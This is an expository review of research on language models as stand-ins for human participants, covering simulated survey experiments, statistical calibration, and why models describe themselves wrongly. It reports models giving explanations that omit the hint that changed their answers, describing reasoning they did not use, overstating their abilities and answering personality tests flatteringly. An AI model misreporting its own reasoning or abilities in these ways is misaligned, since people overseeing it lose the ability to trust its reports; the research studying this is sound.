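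Suppose that in such a test a model chooses option C for 10 of 100 questions, and for 60 when the prompt includes a hint that points to C. If the model would otherwise have answered as before, the hint changed at least 50 answers. If only 15 of the model's explanations mention the hint, at least 35 leave out something that changed the answer.

Other parts of those explanations may still be true. A hint might decide between two options that the model would otherwise have found nearly equal, and the reasons the model gives might have played some part. But a complete explanation would have mentioned the hint.

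The same approach could test a model's moral reasons. Suppose a model condemns a runner for taking a shortcut in a marathon and explains that the runner cheated. A researcher can change the story so that the runner completes the course honestly. If the model condemns the runner just as strongly, its verdict did not depend on the cheating. GPT-4o-mini's ratings stayed almost the same after this change, so an explanation that cited cheating would not have accounted for them.

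Wu and Dreher cite both papers on hidden influences as a reason not to rely on models' own explanations. They looked instead at how the ratings related to one another and changed between versions of the story. That method also has limits, but it does not require the model to describe its own workings accurately, an ability that must be tested in separate experiments.

### When a model predicts people very well

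If a model's explanations are unreliable, a researcher might hope to tell from its predictions whether it reasons as people do, since a model that could predict what people do in hundreds of situations might seem likely to work as they do. The strongest candidate for such a model is Centaur, the further-trained version of Llama 3.1 that Marcel Binz and his colleagues presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

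*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) reports that Centaur's additional training data contained over 10 million responses from about 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. It also outperformed them on tasks absent from its training data (*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, 2026), so memorising each experiment does not fully explain its success.

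A cognitive model is a proposed account of how people do a task, usually in the form of a few equations. A simple model of learning, for instance, says that after each reward r, a person updates the value V that they expect from an option:

new V = V + α(r − V)

The number α is the person's learning rate. A researcher who estimates it at 0.1 for one group and 0.4 for another can say that the second group gives more weight to recent rewards, and can test that claim with an experiment. Centaur may predict the next choice more accurately, but none of its billions of parameters has such a clear psychological meaning.

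Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues make this objection in *Centaur: A model without a theory*. They consider the collection of experiments valuable but argue that predicting behaviour does not explain it. They also say that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely enough to show whether it accounts for many of the effects that matter to psychological theory.

Their remaining complaint is that Centaur lacks the basic limits of human minds, and therefore behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment or under absurd instructions. In a news story, O'Grady (2025) reports critics' examples, including that Centaur recalls far more digits than people can and has superhuman reaction times. A theory of memory should explain the limits of human memory, so a model without them fails as a theory even if it predicts many other results. Centaur's ratings of the reworded moral scenarios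 moved less than people's did, which suggests a similar weakness.

Good predictions can also come from more than one kind of system. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) tested several general-purpose language models on one of the decision tasks used to evaluate Centaur. All of them predicted people's choices better than the cognitive model did. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person actually made. Centaur's score was lower, and so better, than that of Llama Maverick, a general-purpose model from Meta, but only by 0.028, which was not statistically significant. This gap means that Centaur gave people's actual choices a probability about 3% higher, in relative terms, on average.

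On this task, then, much of Centaur's success did not require training on psychology experiments. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* also raises the possibility that the model predicts responses without doing the tasks as people do. For example, if participants tend to repeat their last choice, a model could predict the next one from that tendency while ignoring the task instructions.

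The dispute is partly about what a model is for. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) contrasts two attitudes to models that nobody fully understands. Some researchers accept such a model if its record shows that it is likely to give correct results. Others also want to know how it works, because a flawed procedure can produce correct results. A good record might be enough for someone who wants to try out an experiment before running it. Musslick (2025) compares a reliable simulator of participants to AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and so lets researchers test ideas faster. But Orr and colleagues are concerned with theories of the mind, and they see Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

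Bowers had a similar argument with researchers who use deep neural networks, which include language models, as models of the mind. In a reply to him and his colleagues, Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defended the networks' great capacity, arguing that it lets researchers study human cognition more broadly while still attending to individual phenomena. That is a reason to use such models in research, but it doesn't satisfy the demand for an explanation.

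A more direct response is to use Centaur to find explanations. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* describes a method in which researchers start with a simple, interpretable model of one task and refine it until it predicts almost as well as Centaur. The gap between the two shows how much predictable behaviour the simple model still misses. Any explanation comes from the refined model, which researchers can inspect and try to disprove. They would still have to test it on people in new versions of the task, because if Centaur predicted better by using a shortcut, a model refined to match it might describe that shortcut.

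## When can model answers be used in research on people?

Model answers can help researchers choose which experiments to run, and they can make an estimate based on human answers slightly more precise. They are not a safe replacement for people, because researchers can only find out how wrong a model is on a new question by asking people that question.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Many studies measure how a change affects people on average, and a model might predict the average effect even if it predicts individuals badly. For example, researchers running a survey experiment might randomly assign people to read one of two vaccination messages, then ask them whether they intend to get vaccinated. The difference between the two groups' average answers is the treatment effect.

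Ashwini Ashokkumar and her colleagues tested GPT-4 on experimental effects in a 2026 study in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The original researchers had registered their plans in advance, so the archive was not a selection of chance findings. GPT-4 received the materials of each experiment and the age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology of imaginary participants. Ashokkumar's team then compared the simulated answers between conditions, as they would have with real ones.

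The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The correlation was about .85 in an earlier version of the study, which the university institute Stanford HAI described in *Social science moves in silico*. Memorised results cannot explain this, because the correlation stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before GPT-4's training cutoff. Several open models also predicted the effects well.

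The sizes of the predicted effects were less accurate, at about twice the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. A study planned around such a prediction would have only about a quarter of the participants it needed. The German newspaper taz reports in *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?* that human forecasters overestimated the effects in the same way. Halving every prediction would remove the average error but leave some predictions too small and others too large.

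GPT-4 did worse on a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. A megastudy tests many interventions on the same outcome, and these involved field experiments, which measure what people do outside a survey. Pooled expert forecasts did about as badly. This may partly be because the interventions in a megastudy all have the same aim, so knowing that some topics produce larger effects than others doesn't help a forecaster. *The AI interviewer* reports that another team predicted the results of 276 field experiments in economics with about 78% accuracy, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how often a simple guess, such as always predicting that the intervention works, would have been right.

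Combining GPT-4's predictions with human ones gave better results than either alone, which suggests that the two make partly different mistakes. GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican participants than for others, although Bickley describes its performance across groups as broadly good.

### Effects that people did not show

Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) had models repeat 156 published experiments from psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. The models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The reproduction rate dropped from 77% to 42% in studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

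Suppose that 10 out of 100 possible interventions work, and that a model has the highest rates of significant results both for interventions that work and for those that don't. It will give significant results for about 8 of the 10 that work and about 75 of the 90 that don't. About 10% of the interventions with significant results will work, which is no better than choosing at random.

This example is a little harsh on the models. The rates of 81% and 83% are the highest across several models and may not come from the same model. Some effects that were not significant in people may also be real, since small studies often miss real effects. Even so, a significant result in a simulation is poor evidence that people would show the effect.

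This is compatible with the good predictions in *Nature*. Statistical significance depends on the size of an effect, the variation in the answers and the number of answers. Model answers vary too little, and a researcher can generate thousands of them for a few dollars, so even a tiny difference in the model's behaviour will be statistically significant. Even if the predicted effects are all too large, their order can still be informative.

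In an earlier version of their study, cited in *The AI interviewer*, Cui, Li and Zhou reported that GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. In an interaction, the influence of one feature depends on another, as when the agent's intention matters more for a serious harm than for a minor one. Moral psychologists often use interactions to choose between theories, so the lower figure may be more relevant to them.

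### Why success does not carry over

Hullman and colleagues distinguish three strategies for using model answers:

- Validate, then simulate: the researcher checks that a model matches people on some questions and then uses the model alone on related ones.
- Simulate, then validate: she uses the model to search for promising studies and then runs those studies with people.
- Statistical calibration: she puts the same questions to a sample of people and to the model, measures how the model's answers differ, and uses this to correct an estimate that also draws on many more model answers.

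Researchers would save the most money by first validating a model and then using it to simulate people. Hullman and colleagues give the example of researchers who found that models behave much like people in trust games and concluded that models could be used to study human trust more broadly. Others have proposed simulating people who are hard to recruit, people from the past, or participants in experiments that would be unethical to run.

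A model that matches people's answers on one task can do very badly on another. In *Can large language models help predict results*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-3.5 had succeeded with moral ratings, but its forecasts had a correlation of only .07 with the real effects. The correlation was .89 for GPT-4's forecasts and .87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts.

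Even small errors on exactly the right questions can ruin a conclusion. Suppose liberals and conservatives both give an act an average rating of 3.0, and a model predicts 3.2 for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives. Each prediction is off by only 0.2, and the errors cancel in the overall average. But a researcher who compares the two groups will find a political divide of 0.4 points that doesn't exist. In general,

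error in the difference = average error for group 1 − average error for group 2

Taking this difference removes a constant error, but not one that varies with what the researcher is studying. If that kind of error is present, adding more simulated participants will only make her more confident in the wrong result. Models tend to exaggerate the link between ideology and opinion, which produces errors of this kind.

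Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels agreed with people's 90% of the time. When the researchers used those labels in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time.

Treatment effects have the same weakness, since they are also differences between groups. *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and Gemini models on 11 interventions meant to change people's beliefs, support for policies and actions. Models that reproduced the pattern of people's answers could still be wrong about how much an intervention changed those answers. The countries where the models best matched people's answers also differed from those where they best matched the effects.

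Ludwig and colleagues, in *Large Language Models* (2024), identified two conditions that must hold for model answers to replace human ones safely. The questions must not have appeared in the model's training data, and the model's errors must not change any average that the analysis depends on. In the example of the two political groups, the average error must be zero in each group separately. A researcher can meet the first condition by using questions written after the training cutoff. To check the second, she needs to know how the people in her study would have answered, which would make the model's answers unnecessary.

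Researchers can estimate a model's accuracy on untested scenarios if these belong to a fixed set from which the tested ones were drawn at random. Manning and Horton (2025) define the full set in advance, for instance by combining different numbers of players and sums of money in a game, and then choose at random which scenarios to give to people. If people answer a random 50 of 500 scenarios, the model's average error on those 50 is a fair estimate of its average error on the other 450. This holds even if the model has memorised some scenarios, because a random sample tends to include them in the same proportion as the full set. The estimate does not apply to scenarios outside the 500, and a model with a low average error can still get comparisons between groups wrong.

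Researchers seldom test whether a model's predictions match people's responses to new scenarios. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, and only one of those studies did this. Schröder and colleagues recommend checking a model against human responses for every new application, which is sensible because little is known about when a model that has matched people will stop doing so.

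### Choosing what to test on people

If a researcher uses a model only to decide what to study, its mistakes need not end up in her conclusions. She might have twenty versions of a message but only enough money to test five. She can use the model to simulate responses to all twenty, test the five most promising with people, and report only the human results. Human pilot studies are often too small to identify the best versions reliably, because their results vary so much by chance.

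The model's ranking will be least reliable for small effects, which are typical in the social sciences. Hullman and colleagues describe four simulated experiments on social situations such as bargaining over a mug. The model correctly predicted the direction of the effect for 10 of the 12 relationships tested, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller effects.

Screening can also hide the model's mistakes. If the model ranks an effective message sixteenth out of twenty, nobody will test it on people, so nobody will discover the error. Over time, researchers could end up studying mostly the effects that models can predict. Testing a few randomly chosen low-ranked messages as well would partly address this. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories report their simulated results alongside the final human ones, which would gradually show how far such rankings can be trusted in each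 field.

Some uses of models in planning a study don't require them to predict people accurately. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Jessica Hullman proposes using models to challenge a researcher's expectations. A model can generate data in which the effect is half as large as the researcher hopes, or strong in a few people and absent in the rest. The researcher can then check whether the planned analysis would detect this. The data only have to be possible for this check to work. Researchers could also simulate published experiments and prioritize replicating those whose results look fragile.

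### Correcting the model with human answers

In statistical calibration, a researcher collects answers from n people and has the model predict the answer of each of them from facts such as age and education. The model also predicts answers for a much larger number, N, of other profiles from the same population. The method that Hullman and colleagues describe, called prediction-powered inference, estimates the population's average answer as follows:

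estimate = human average + w × (model's average on the N profiles − model's average on the n people)

The weight w determines how much the model's predictions count. Suppose 200 people give an act an average rating of 2.0, while the model's predictions average 3.0 for the same people and 2.8 for 2,000 other profiles. If w is 0.5, the estimate is 2.0 + 0.5 × (2.8 − 3.0) = 1.9.

The model's ratings are a full point too high for the people who answered, but this doesn't distort the estimate, because both of the model's averages include the same excess and subtracting one from the other removes it. The remaining difference of 0.2 suggests that the 200 people happen to be slightly more lenient than the population they came from. The correction moves the estimate partway towards the one a more typical sample would have given.

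The model's predictions contain noise as well, so a badly chosen weight can make the estimate worse. If sₕ and sₘ are the standard deviations of the people's answers and the model's predictions, and r is the correlation between them, the variance of the estimate is

variance = sₕ²/n + w²sₘ²(1/n + 1/N) − 2w·r·sₕsₘ/n

The variance measures how much the estimate would change if the researcher repeated the study with new samples. It is smallest when w = r(sₕ/sₘ) × N/(N + n), and at that weight it equals

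smallest variance = (sₕ²/n) × [1 − r²N/(N + n)]

The first factor, sₕ²/n, is the variance of an estimate based on the people alone. The second shows how much the model reduces that variance. If the model's predictions are unrelated to people's answers, r and the best weight are both 0, and the estimate is simply the average of the human answers.

Dividing n by the second factor gives the effective sample size, which is the number of people needed for an equally precise estimate without a model. The table shows the effective sample size for 200 people.

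| Correlation between predictions and people's answers | Effective sample with 2,000 model answers | Effective sample with unlimited model answers |
|---|---|---|
| .20 | 208 | 208 |
| .28 | 215 | 217 |
| .35 | 225 | 228 |
| .70 | 361 | 392 |

With a correlation of .70, the researcher would need 161 fewer participants. With a correlation of .28, which Llama 3.3 achieved when it answered as individual survey respondents, she would need 15 fewer, and generating millions more answers would reduce the number by only two more. With unlimited model answers, the share of participants saved is r², the square of the correlation, so a model that explains half of the variation in people's answers roughly halves the sample a study needs. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule of thumb.

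The correlation in this formula is between the model's predictions and individual people's answers to the question being studied. This correlation is easy to confuse with the much higher ones between a model's ratings and human averages across many different acts. Entering the .95 from the 2023 study would make 200 people count as 1,114, but the .95 doesn't measure whether the model can distinguish a lenient person from a strict one. Even .28, which comes from pooling many questions and countries, is probably too high for a single question in a single country.

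#### What the method assumes

Calibration can work even if the model is inaccurate or biased, but two other conditions must hold. The n people and the N profiles must come from the same population, or the researcher must know enough about both to reweight them. If the people are all students and the profiles describe the general public, the model's error may differ between the two groups, in which case it won't cancel. The model's training data must also exclude the answers collected in the study. This condition is weaker than the one for replacing people, because it allows the training data to include reports of similar experiments.

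The human sample must be large enough to measure the model's errors. In simulations from *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the formulas became noticeably inaccurate with fewer than 20 human answers. Even a study of 200 people may include only 15 from a particular minority, and correcting the overall average does not correct the average for that group. A researcher comparing groups has to calibrate the estimated difference between them.

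The standard version of the method also requires answers that are independent of one another. Repeated answers from the same person, or answers from pupils in the same few classrooms, contain less information than the same number of independent answers.

#### How much it has saved so far

In practice, the gains have been small. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 model predictions. This raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, a gain of about 13%. Another team applied the method to two large social surveys with 100 human responses and gained up to 14%. By the formula above, gains of this size correspond to a correlation of roughly .35.

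Better models should increase the gains. Training models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments improved their predictions for studies outside the training data (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). But people's own inconsistency limits how large the gains can become.

A model can contain a lot of information about how people answer a question and still add little to a study of it. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures this information by the model's equivalent sample size, the smallest amount of human data a conventional method would need to predict as well as the model does. When individual answers are mostly noise, even a method trained on thousands of people might make predictions that correlate at only .3 with new people's answers. A model that predicted equally well would have a large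 equivalent sample size, but using it would reduce the number of participants needed for a 200-person study by fewer than 20.

Calibration also works for randomised experiments. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, consider experiments in which the model predicts a response for everyone but the researchers observe only some of the real responses. Their estimates of the treatment effect are unbiased even in small samples, meaning that the estimates would be right on average if the experiment were repeated many times. The estimate from a single experiment can still be far from the true effect, as it can without a model.

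### The case against replacing participants

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues suggested using models in moral psychology to generate hypotheses, pilot test items and corroborate human data. Harding and colleagues found these uses fairly plausible but denied that any of them replaces participants. Researchers never needed participants to generate hypotheses, and corroborating human data requires having some. Pilots still need people because one of their purposes is to find out where participants will misread a question, and models misread questions too rarely to show this.

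The last of these arguments is now weaker. GPT-5 predicted fairly well which scenarios people would find confusing, so a model that understands a sentence can still predict that others won't. It may still fail to predict a misunderstanding that nobody has written about.

Harding and colleagues also consider the hope that a future model will be accurate enough to replace participants. They answer that moral opinion would keep changing after the model's training. Developers could train a new model every few months, but researchers would still have to ask people to find out whether the new model matched current opinion.

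Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, objects on broader grounds. The published version, *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, names these mistakes:

- equating the prediction of text with human intelligence
- treating a model as the average human
- taking agreement between models and people as an explanation of human thought
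- anthropomorphising models
- treating a social identity as if it fixed what a person thinks
- substituting model data for human evidence

Lin bases an argument about intelligence on the fact that people learn through their bodies and from one another, while a model learns only from text. Lin expects a model's completion of "Mao Zedong was" to depend on whether its training text was in English, traditional Chinese or simplified Chinese, and on whether post-training rewarded neutrality. On this view, the model has no opinion of Mao. Lin adds that no practical algorithm could behave like a person in all circumstances.

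If this is right, it is a good reason not to call a model a participant, but a weaker reason not to use one as an instrument. A calibrated estimate uses only the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers, which the researcher measures in her own study. It doesn't assume that the model has opinions or resembles a person. The model also has to be useful only for one set of questions, which is a much lower requirement than behaving like a person in all circumstances.

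The objection about the average human is more practical. Lin points out that developers train models on a biased selection of text, then try to make them better than the average person at many tasks. This is why the simulated participants gave the exact melting point of aluminium. Calibration can correct such an error in an average, but a researcher who uses the model only to search for ideas will not notice it until she runs the study with people.

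Treating identities as fixed is dangerous in pilot studies for the same reason. Persona prompts tend to exaggerate political differences, so a policy that seems to divide the parties in a simulation may not divide them at all. A researcher who goes on to collect human data will discover the mistake. But a company or politician who wants a quick reading of public opinion may be tempted to stop at the simulation, as Bickley also warns.

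Substituting model data for human evidence is the most serious of the six mistakes Lin describes, because it is circular. To show that a model can stand in for people on a new question, a researcher needs people's answers to that question, which are the data the model was supposed to make unnecessary. Ludwig and colleagues use a different argument to reach the same conclusion, that simulated participants can amplify a human sample but can't fully replace it.

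Piloting and calibration avoid the circularity by keeping people in the study, so they accept the objection more than they answer it. But Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to measure a model's errors might be just as happy using those answers alone. With 200 participants and a gain of 15, she probably would be. The extra work may be worthwhile in a large health study, where each participant is expensive and a small gain in precision could affect a decision.

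Other problems would remain even if the models improved greatly. Companies can change or withdraw a model without notice, as Bickley points out, which may prevent other researchers from repeating the work. The sociologist Josef Brüderl, quoted in taz, fears a degenerative process in which simulated results enter the data used for the next simulations. A published simulation that is wrong about people could then lead later models to repeat the error, and their agreement with it would look like a replication.

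Researchers also cannot calibrate a model in many of the cases where simulated participants would be most valuable. If a group is too small or too suspicious of researchers to recruit, or an experiment would be too harmful to run, there may be no human answers with which to measure the model's errors. For people in the past, old surveys can supply some answers, but only to questions asked at the time.

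## Why do models describe themselves wrongly?

A model can answer questions about people by drawing on the enormous amount of text they have written about themselves, but no comparable text exists about the model. Most of what it has learned to say after the word "I" comes from people or other AI systems, and later training and the prompt correct only some of it. A self-description, meaning anything a model says about its own nature, values, abilities, knowledge or reasoning, can therefore be fluent but wrong.

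The table lists four sources of self-descriptions, with a typical error from each and a test that would reveal it.

| Source | Typical error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| People's writing about themselves | The model says it added two numbers by carrying the one | Trace the computation inside the model |
| Writing by or about other AI systems | The model gives another model's name | Ask for its name without supplying one in the prompt |
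| Post-training on how to speak of itself | The model claims traits that its behaviour doesn't show | Compare the stated traits with its choices in a task |
| Facts in the prompt | The model denies knowing something because the prompt gives an early date | Remove the date and see whether its accuracy changes |

### What the training text leaves out

Developers collect most of a model's pretraining text before the model exists, so that text can't contain results from testing the finished model and often doesn't contain its name. It does contain a great deal about earlier models. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, conclude that a model has no information about what it is unless its developer provides it.

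A developer can supply the missing facts in post-training or in a system prompt, which is text given to the model before the user's first message. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that the web versions of the models it studied all appeared to have system prompts containing their identity. Without a system prompt, several models gave uncertain answers about which model they were. A chatbot that gives its correct name may be repeating it from the prompt.

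### Models that give another model's name

Google's chatbot Bard once told a user in Chinese that the Chinese company Baidu had developed it, and gave the same answer when the user asked again in English. Li and colleagues tested 27 models in 2024 and found that seven (26%) misidentified themselves. They also compared the models' outputs and found them too different for one model to be a relabelled copy of another.

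Two surveys posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026 measured how often models misidentify themselves, excluding services that insert hidden system prompts. *Some models don't identify with their official name* tested 102 models in English and Chinese, and more than a third gave another model's name at least once. The highest rates were 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, released in December 2025, and 39% for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. The rate for DeepSeek V3, released in December 2024, was 16%.

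*Who do LLMs self identify as* extended the test to 190 models and eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. The rate across all the models was about 8%, so the half above the median must have averaged about 15% or more, and a minority made most of the mistakes.

Ordinary web text can cause the error. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, much of the text in which an AI assistant introduced itself came from ChatGPT, and new assistants often introduced themselves in the same way. Another possible cause is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, of using fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled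 AI Models for Gains* (2026). The accusation fits the behaviour of three Kimi K2 models, which named Claude in 95% to 100% of their wrong answers.

A wrong name is still weak evidence of copying. Claude models have also called themselves Qwen and DeepSeek, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese, where much of the text written by AI assistants probably comes from Chinese models. The pattern of the mistakes is more informative than their frequency. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name 88% of the time but used more than a dozen different names, which suggests that it had no settled identity.

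Developers can apparently correct much of this. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity. Kimi K2.5 gave a false identity in 61% of conversations, but its successor, K2.6, did so in only 11%.

### Misjudging what it knows

A model also has to learn its training cutoff from its developer, because nothing in the training text marks the last document as the last. If the model tries to infer the date from how much it knows about each year, it will tend to guess too early, because people keep writing about events for years afterwards and the final months before the cutoff are thinly covered.

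OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave its knowledge cutoff as September 2021, although OpenAI had declared it as July 2024. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested the model on events from different dates and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. *LLMLagBench* suggests that post-training may have made the model too cautious about what it claims to know. The model may instead have picked up the date from text by or about an older model, since September 2021 was the cutoff of the original ChatGPT.

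The cutoff date a developer reports isn't fully reliable either. *Dated Data* (2024) found that models' knowledge of particular sources often ended at a different date from the one reported, partly because web collections contain older material than their dates suggest. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may also extend a few months past its stated cutoff.

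In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models' knowledge of individual facts with their claims to know them. They used 2,226 questions about American economic data, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. The model first had to choose the right value from three or four options. A separate prompt offered each value twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.

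GPT-5 gave the right value for 76% of the facts but claimed to know only 38%. These two figures exaggerate the gap because they cover different sets of facts. The 76% is based on 1,340 facts, which exclude those that a model could get right by assuming that little had changed since the previous month. The 38% includes them. Some of the right answers will also have been lucky guesses. If a model either knows a fact or guesses at random, then

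share known = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Chance was about 27%, so GPT-5 got roughly (0.76 − 0.27)/0.73, or 67%, of the facts right without guessing. The table gives approximate figures for four models with this correction applied and the claims recalculated for the same 1,340 facts.

| Model | Answered correctly | Known, allowing for guesses | Claimed to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 45% |
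| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 29% |
| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 22% | 52% |

GPT-5 still understated its knowledge, while Llama claimed to know more than twice as much as it did. Llama's accuracy fell to chance for events after mid-2021, but it claimed to know about events up to early 2023. DeepSeek claimed to know about the right number of facts but often chose the wrong ones. It got 65% of the facts it claimed to know right, and 48% of those it said it did not know.

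Qian and colleagues found that telling GPT-5 to assume an earlier date changed what it claimed to know much more than what it answered correctly. For each fact, they told it to assume that the date was the last day of the preceding month. The rate at which GPT-5 claimed to know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. In one case, GPT-5 was told that it was the end of December 2020. It denied knowing Intel's share price a month later, then "predicted" it correctly. A model that simulates someone from the past could similarly deny all knowledge of later events while that knowledge still influences its answers.

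### Misjudging what it can do

GPT-5 was underconfident about facts, but models tend to be overconfident about tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, 2025) found that every model tested overestimated its chances of success, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail. If a model gave itself an 80% chance on the tasks it would complete and 70% on those it would fail, it would have some idea of which were harder for it, but it would be badly overconfident if it failed most of the tasks overall.

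In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Gemini estimated a 77% chance of success on average after the task was over, but the actual success rate was 22%. Telling models to look for bugs in the work made their estimates more accurate, though still too high.

The age of the training text can't be the only reason models describe themselves wrongly, because a model assessing a finished task has access to the work itself. Barkan found that several leading models became more overconfident as they progressed through multi-step tasks. Showing models their earlier failures made some of them more realistic, but not others.

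### How a model added 36 and 59

A model can describe its reasoning wrongly even when its answer is right. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. The model correctly answered 95, but when asked how, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9.

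The researchers also traced how the model computed the answer. They identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to recognisable things such as a number ending in 6, and followed how these features influenced one another and the answer. They found that the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit from the last digits of the two numbers.

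Suppose the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. The second route computes only the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Only 95 meets both conditions, so the model can reach the answer without carrying a digit.

Other models also seem to add differently from the school method. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which combines rotations. A simplified version uses a dial with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 is a turn of 216 degrees and 9 is a turn of 324. Together they make 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The dial gives the last digit, while position along the helix's length can represent the size of the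 number.

Claude most likely described carrying because it learned to add and learned to explain addition from different examples. Training a model to predict the number after "36 + 59 =" rewards any computation that produces 95. Training it to predict an explanation rewards the words a teacher or pupil would write, which describe carrying, whether or not the model adds that way.

The model also gave its explanation only after its answer. If the prompt had asked for the steps first, the model could have used the digits it wrote to compute the answer, and its description would have been closer to the truth.

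This example shows that a plausible self-description can be wrong, but not how often this happens. Addition is unusually easy to check because researchers know which intermediate results to look for. They don't know this for moral verdicts, which is one reason to test a model's stated moral reasons by changing the prompt instead.

### What personality questionnaires measure

Psychologists often measure personality by asking people how well statements such as "I get nervous easily" describe them. The most common questionnaires cover the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Salecha (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied how many items they saw at once. When a model saw enough items to recognise a personality test, its answers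 shifted towards the traits that people admire.

The shift toward flattering answers was 1.20 human standard deviations for GPT-4 and 0.98 for Llama 3. The larger shift would move an average person into roughly the top 12% of the population. People also flatter themselves on questionnaires, so the models may have learned this from human writing. But post-training could have the same effect by rewarding pleasant and helpful answers.

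*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compares six models with their post-trained versions. On questionnaires, the post-trained models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and their answers were generally more consistent. A researcher who saw only these answers might conclude that the models had acquired stable personalities.

The next experiment tested whether the stated traits predicted behaviour. Twelve post-trained models did tasks that psychologists use with people. In one, the model chose how many cards to turn over, with rewards for good cards and penalties for bad ones. In another, it answered a moral dilemma and then saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion, to test whether it would change its answer. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those matched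 the direction found in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

The self-descriptions may still have been useful. A trait might predict a model's behaviour in a different way than it predicts people's, and the comparison with human patterns would count that as a failure. The analysis also relied partly on repeated runs of the same model, whose stated traits may have varied too little to predict anything. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of the links between traits and behaviour in the same direction as in people.

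A further experiment is more convincing because it changed the traits models reported a lot. Prompting the models to be agreeable greatly increased their reported agreeableness, but had little or no consistent effect on how often they gave in to the user. Prompting them to be self-controlled raised their reported self-control without reliably changing how many risks they took. A persona prompt for a simulated participant might likewise produce the right personality scores and the wrong behaviour.

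### Descriptions that would fit any assistant

Questionnaires written for people may be a poor way to ask a model about itself. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) instead asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine published tests, including how often they would abandon a correct answer if the user objected. They then compared each model's predictions with its measured behaviour across different situations. The study covered small models as well as recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5.

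The average correlation between the models' predictions about themselves and their actual behaviour was .04, so the predictions were almost useless. The correlation rose to .24 when the model saw the exact test questions. But a model that saw the same questions and predicted how capable AI agents in general would behave did about as well, at .28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves did better, at .35. The larger models' self-predictions were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models'.

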